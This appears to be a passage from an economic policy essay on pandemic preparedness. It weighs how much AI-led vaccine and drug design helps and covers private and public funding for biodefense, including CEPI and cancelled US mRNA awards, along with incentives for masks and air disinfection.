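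Faster vaccine design would have made little difference in 2020. Moderna settled the sequence of its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genome, so a model that designed it instantly would have saved at most two days. American regulators authorized the vaccine eleven months later. Making enough vaccine for 70 percent of the world took about two years from the detection of the virus, and most of the delay came from expanding production.

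AI should matter more for diseases where nobody has a good countermeasure design. One of the most advanced products of AI-led discovery is rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule, and had a candidate ready for further testing in about 18 months. Encouraging results from a trial of 71 patients came out in 2025, more than four years later. The company still needs larger trials before it can sell the drug.

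Trials are particularly difficult for a disease that isn't circulating, because few participants would be exposed to it. Emergent's evidence that its newer anthrax vaccine works after exposure comes only from animals. AI can help choose better countermeasures to test, but it doesn't solve the shortage of exposed participants.

AI could reduce the number of failures. About 70 percent of vaccine programs that reached clinical trials over two decades failed, so funders have to back several at once. Glennerster and colleagues compare portfolios of four COVID-19 candidates from the summer of 2020. The four that looked best individually had a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success, but three of them used the same technology. Swapping one of those for an mRNA vaccine, which had a lower chance of success on its own, raised the portfolio's chance to 66 percent. Candidates designed with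 AI may also fail together if every company relies on similar models trained on similar data, so twenty candidates could offer little more protection than five.

AI may do the most for readiness by reducing how much of a drug each person needs. Red Queen Bio's chief executive, Nikolai Eroshenko, told the Wall Street Journal that "the tighter they bind, the less of them you need". In the factory example, halving the dose would let a plant half the size supply the same 500 million people. If that plant cost $500 million, the expected revenue of $620 million would cover it, and a company might build it without a subsidy. Eliminating a further $50 million in design costs would not have closed the original gap of $380 million.

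Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI helps attackers sooner than defenders because the physical infrastructure for defense improves more slowly than computing. This is a judgment, not a measurement, and attackers also need laboratory skills and equipment. But even with cheaper design, an attacker needs only enough of a pathogen to start an outbreak, while defenders may need billions of doses.

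A good design can also fail for lack of customers. Scientists at the University of Washington used computers, with methods older than today's AI, to design the protein structure in SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine. South Korea approved it in June 2022. The vaccine worked, but most people who wanted a vaccine already had one, and its maker stopped production within months.

### Who has paid so far?

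Investors have put some money into AI biodefense. Valthos, a New York start-up, raised $30 million in 2025. It builds software to assess biological threats and update the designs of vaccines and drugs against them. Its investors are the OpenAI Startup Fund, Lux Capital and Founders Fund, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI-Backed Valthos Raises $30 Million to Combat AI-Enabled Biological Threats*. Red Queen Bio has raised $36 million. OpenAI led its $15 million first round, according to The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025).

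These investors own shares in companies that hope to sell something, so they aren't necessarily giving money away for the public good. Valthos works with government and life sciences organizations, according to Built In NYC's *Valthos Secures $30M Seed Funding for AI Biodefense Systems* (2025). Red Queen Bio's first target, influenza, infects people every winter, so ordinary customers as well as governments might buy an antibody against it.

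OpenAI has further reasons to invest. Its models could help someone make a weapon, and the investment may partly compensate for that risk, like AI developers' grants to open-source maintainers. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, described Valthos as part of a system of "countervailing technologies". The company also plans to give biological defenders "trusted access" to its tools, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. That would make design software a club good, like the restricted models for cybersecurity.

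GMX reports that private investors are filling the gap left by declining US government funding for biodefense, but they have not come close to filling it. The two start-ups' combined $66 million is about a tenth of 1 percent of the $60 billion the global vaccine program would need at the start. Valthos also leaves manufacturing and distribution to drug companies, so its investors aren't paying for the factories.

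Much more private money is available for products that people need every year. In November 2025 Merck agreed to pay about $9.2 billion for Cidara, which was testing a long-acting drug to prevent seasonal flu in people at high risk. That is about 140 times what the two AI start-ups have raised. The drug might also work in a flu pandemic. BARDA, a US government agency, had offered Cidara up to $339 million to develop it for that use, whereas Merck wanted it for seasonal flu.

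Governments can also withdraw funding. In May 2025 the US health department canceled awards worth $766 million for Moderna to develop vaccines against bird flu and other pandemic influenza. In August it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that mRNA vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that the money would go to other types of vaccine. But mRNA vaccines prevented many deaths, and factories can quickly switch them to a new virus, so the fact that their protection against infection faded is a weak reason to abandon them as a reserve.

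The cancellations are a useful test of private demand. Moderna's pandemic flu vaccine had already produced promising results in people, so other investors should have been willing to fund it if they expected a good return. But most of the replacement money that Moderna announced came from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which agreed in December 2025 to pay up to $54.3 million toward a late-stage trial. In January 2026, Moderna's chief executive said that the company didn't plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials because it couldn't earn a return without the American market. This is only one company, and official hostility to vaccines may have deterred investors who would otherwise have been interested.

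CEPI exists largely because this market is missing. Governments and foundations set it up in 2017, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, to pay for vaccines against diseases with epidemic potential. Its priorities include Lassa fever, Nipah and Rift Valley fever, whose victims are mostly too poor and too few to attract drug companies. In return, CEPI asks for terms that keep the vaccines affordable. Moderna, for example, promised to reserve a fifth of its flu vaccine production for poorer countries in a pandemic.

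CEPI has struggled to raise money, as one would expect of a public good. It asked for $3.5 billion for its second five-year plan, and donors at its 2022 summit pledged a little over $1.5 billion, even though COVID-19 was still killing thousands of people a day. The target may not reflect how much was worth spending, but if Glennerster and colleagues are right that rich countries would gain enough from such research to justify funding all of it themselves, those countries were paying too little.

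The US government still buys some countermeasures. Under the U.S. Department of War's *Interagency Agreement*, the National Institutes of Health transfers money to the department, which awards contracts for drugs, tests and protective equipment against pandemic flu, deliberate attacks and new diseases. A start-up with an AI-designed antibody could apply, but it would depend on a customer that has recently changed its plans abruptly.

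### Masks and clean air

People can make and store protective equipment without knowing which disease is coming, which gives it an advantage over a vaccine. AI plays little part in producing this equipment so far.

A mask is rival and easy to withhold, but it protects people nearby as well as the wearer. In a large trial in Bangladesh, villages that received free surgical masks and encouragement to wear them had 11 percent fewer people with symptomatic COVID-19 infections confirmed by antibody tests, even though fewer than half of the villagers wore masks properly. When some of a mask's benefit goes to strangers, some people who would wear a free mask won't buy one.

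Hospitals and employers have a stronger reason to buy in advance. Suppose an electricity company could buy reusable respirators for 10,000 workers at $40 each, or $400,000 in total, and expects an 18 percent chance of a severe pandemic while the respirators last. The purchase pays for itself on average if it would save more than $2.2 million in that pandemic, which seems likely if the alternative is shutting down a power station. Unlike the family that reserved a vaccine dose, the company would already have the respirators in its storeroom.

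Many organizations still don't prepare in advance. American hospitals ran short of masks in early 2020, partly because they kept small inventories to save money. The federal government had handed out about 85 million high-grade masks from its stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them. Prestige Ameritech, a Texas mask maker, expanded production in 2009 and then laid off workers when the orders stopped. A manufacturer with that experience will be reluctant to build spare capacity again without a contract. Masks are simpler to produce than vaccines, though, so waiting until they are needed does less harm.

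Air disinfection uses filters or ultraviolet lamps to remove or kill germs in a room. Everyone in the room shares the cleaner air, and the owner controls who comes in, so the cleaner air is a club good. A firm can pay for it from its ordinary budget. If 200 employees each lose four days a year to airborne infections, at $300 a day, the firm loses $240,000 a year. A system that costs $20,000 a year pays for itself if it prevents more than one in twelve of those lost days. The firm would then be better prepared for a pandemic at no extra cost.

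The system might not achieve this, since employees also catch infections at home and on trains. The savings may also go to someone other than the buyer. If a landlord buys the equipment, the tenant gains from fewer staff sick days, but a tenant with two years left on a lease may not want to share the cost. Schools have a harder problem, because most of the benefit goes to pupils, parents and grandparents, and none of it appears in the school's budget.
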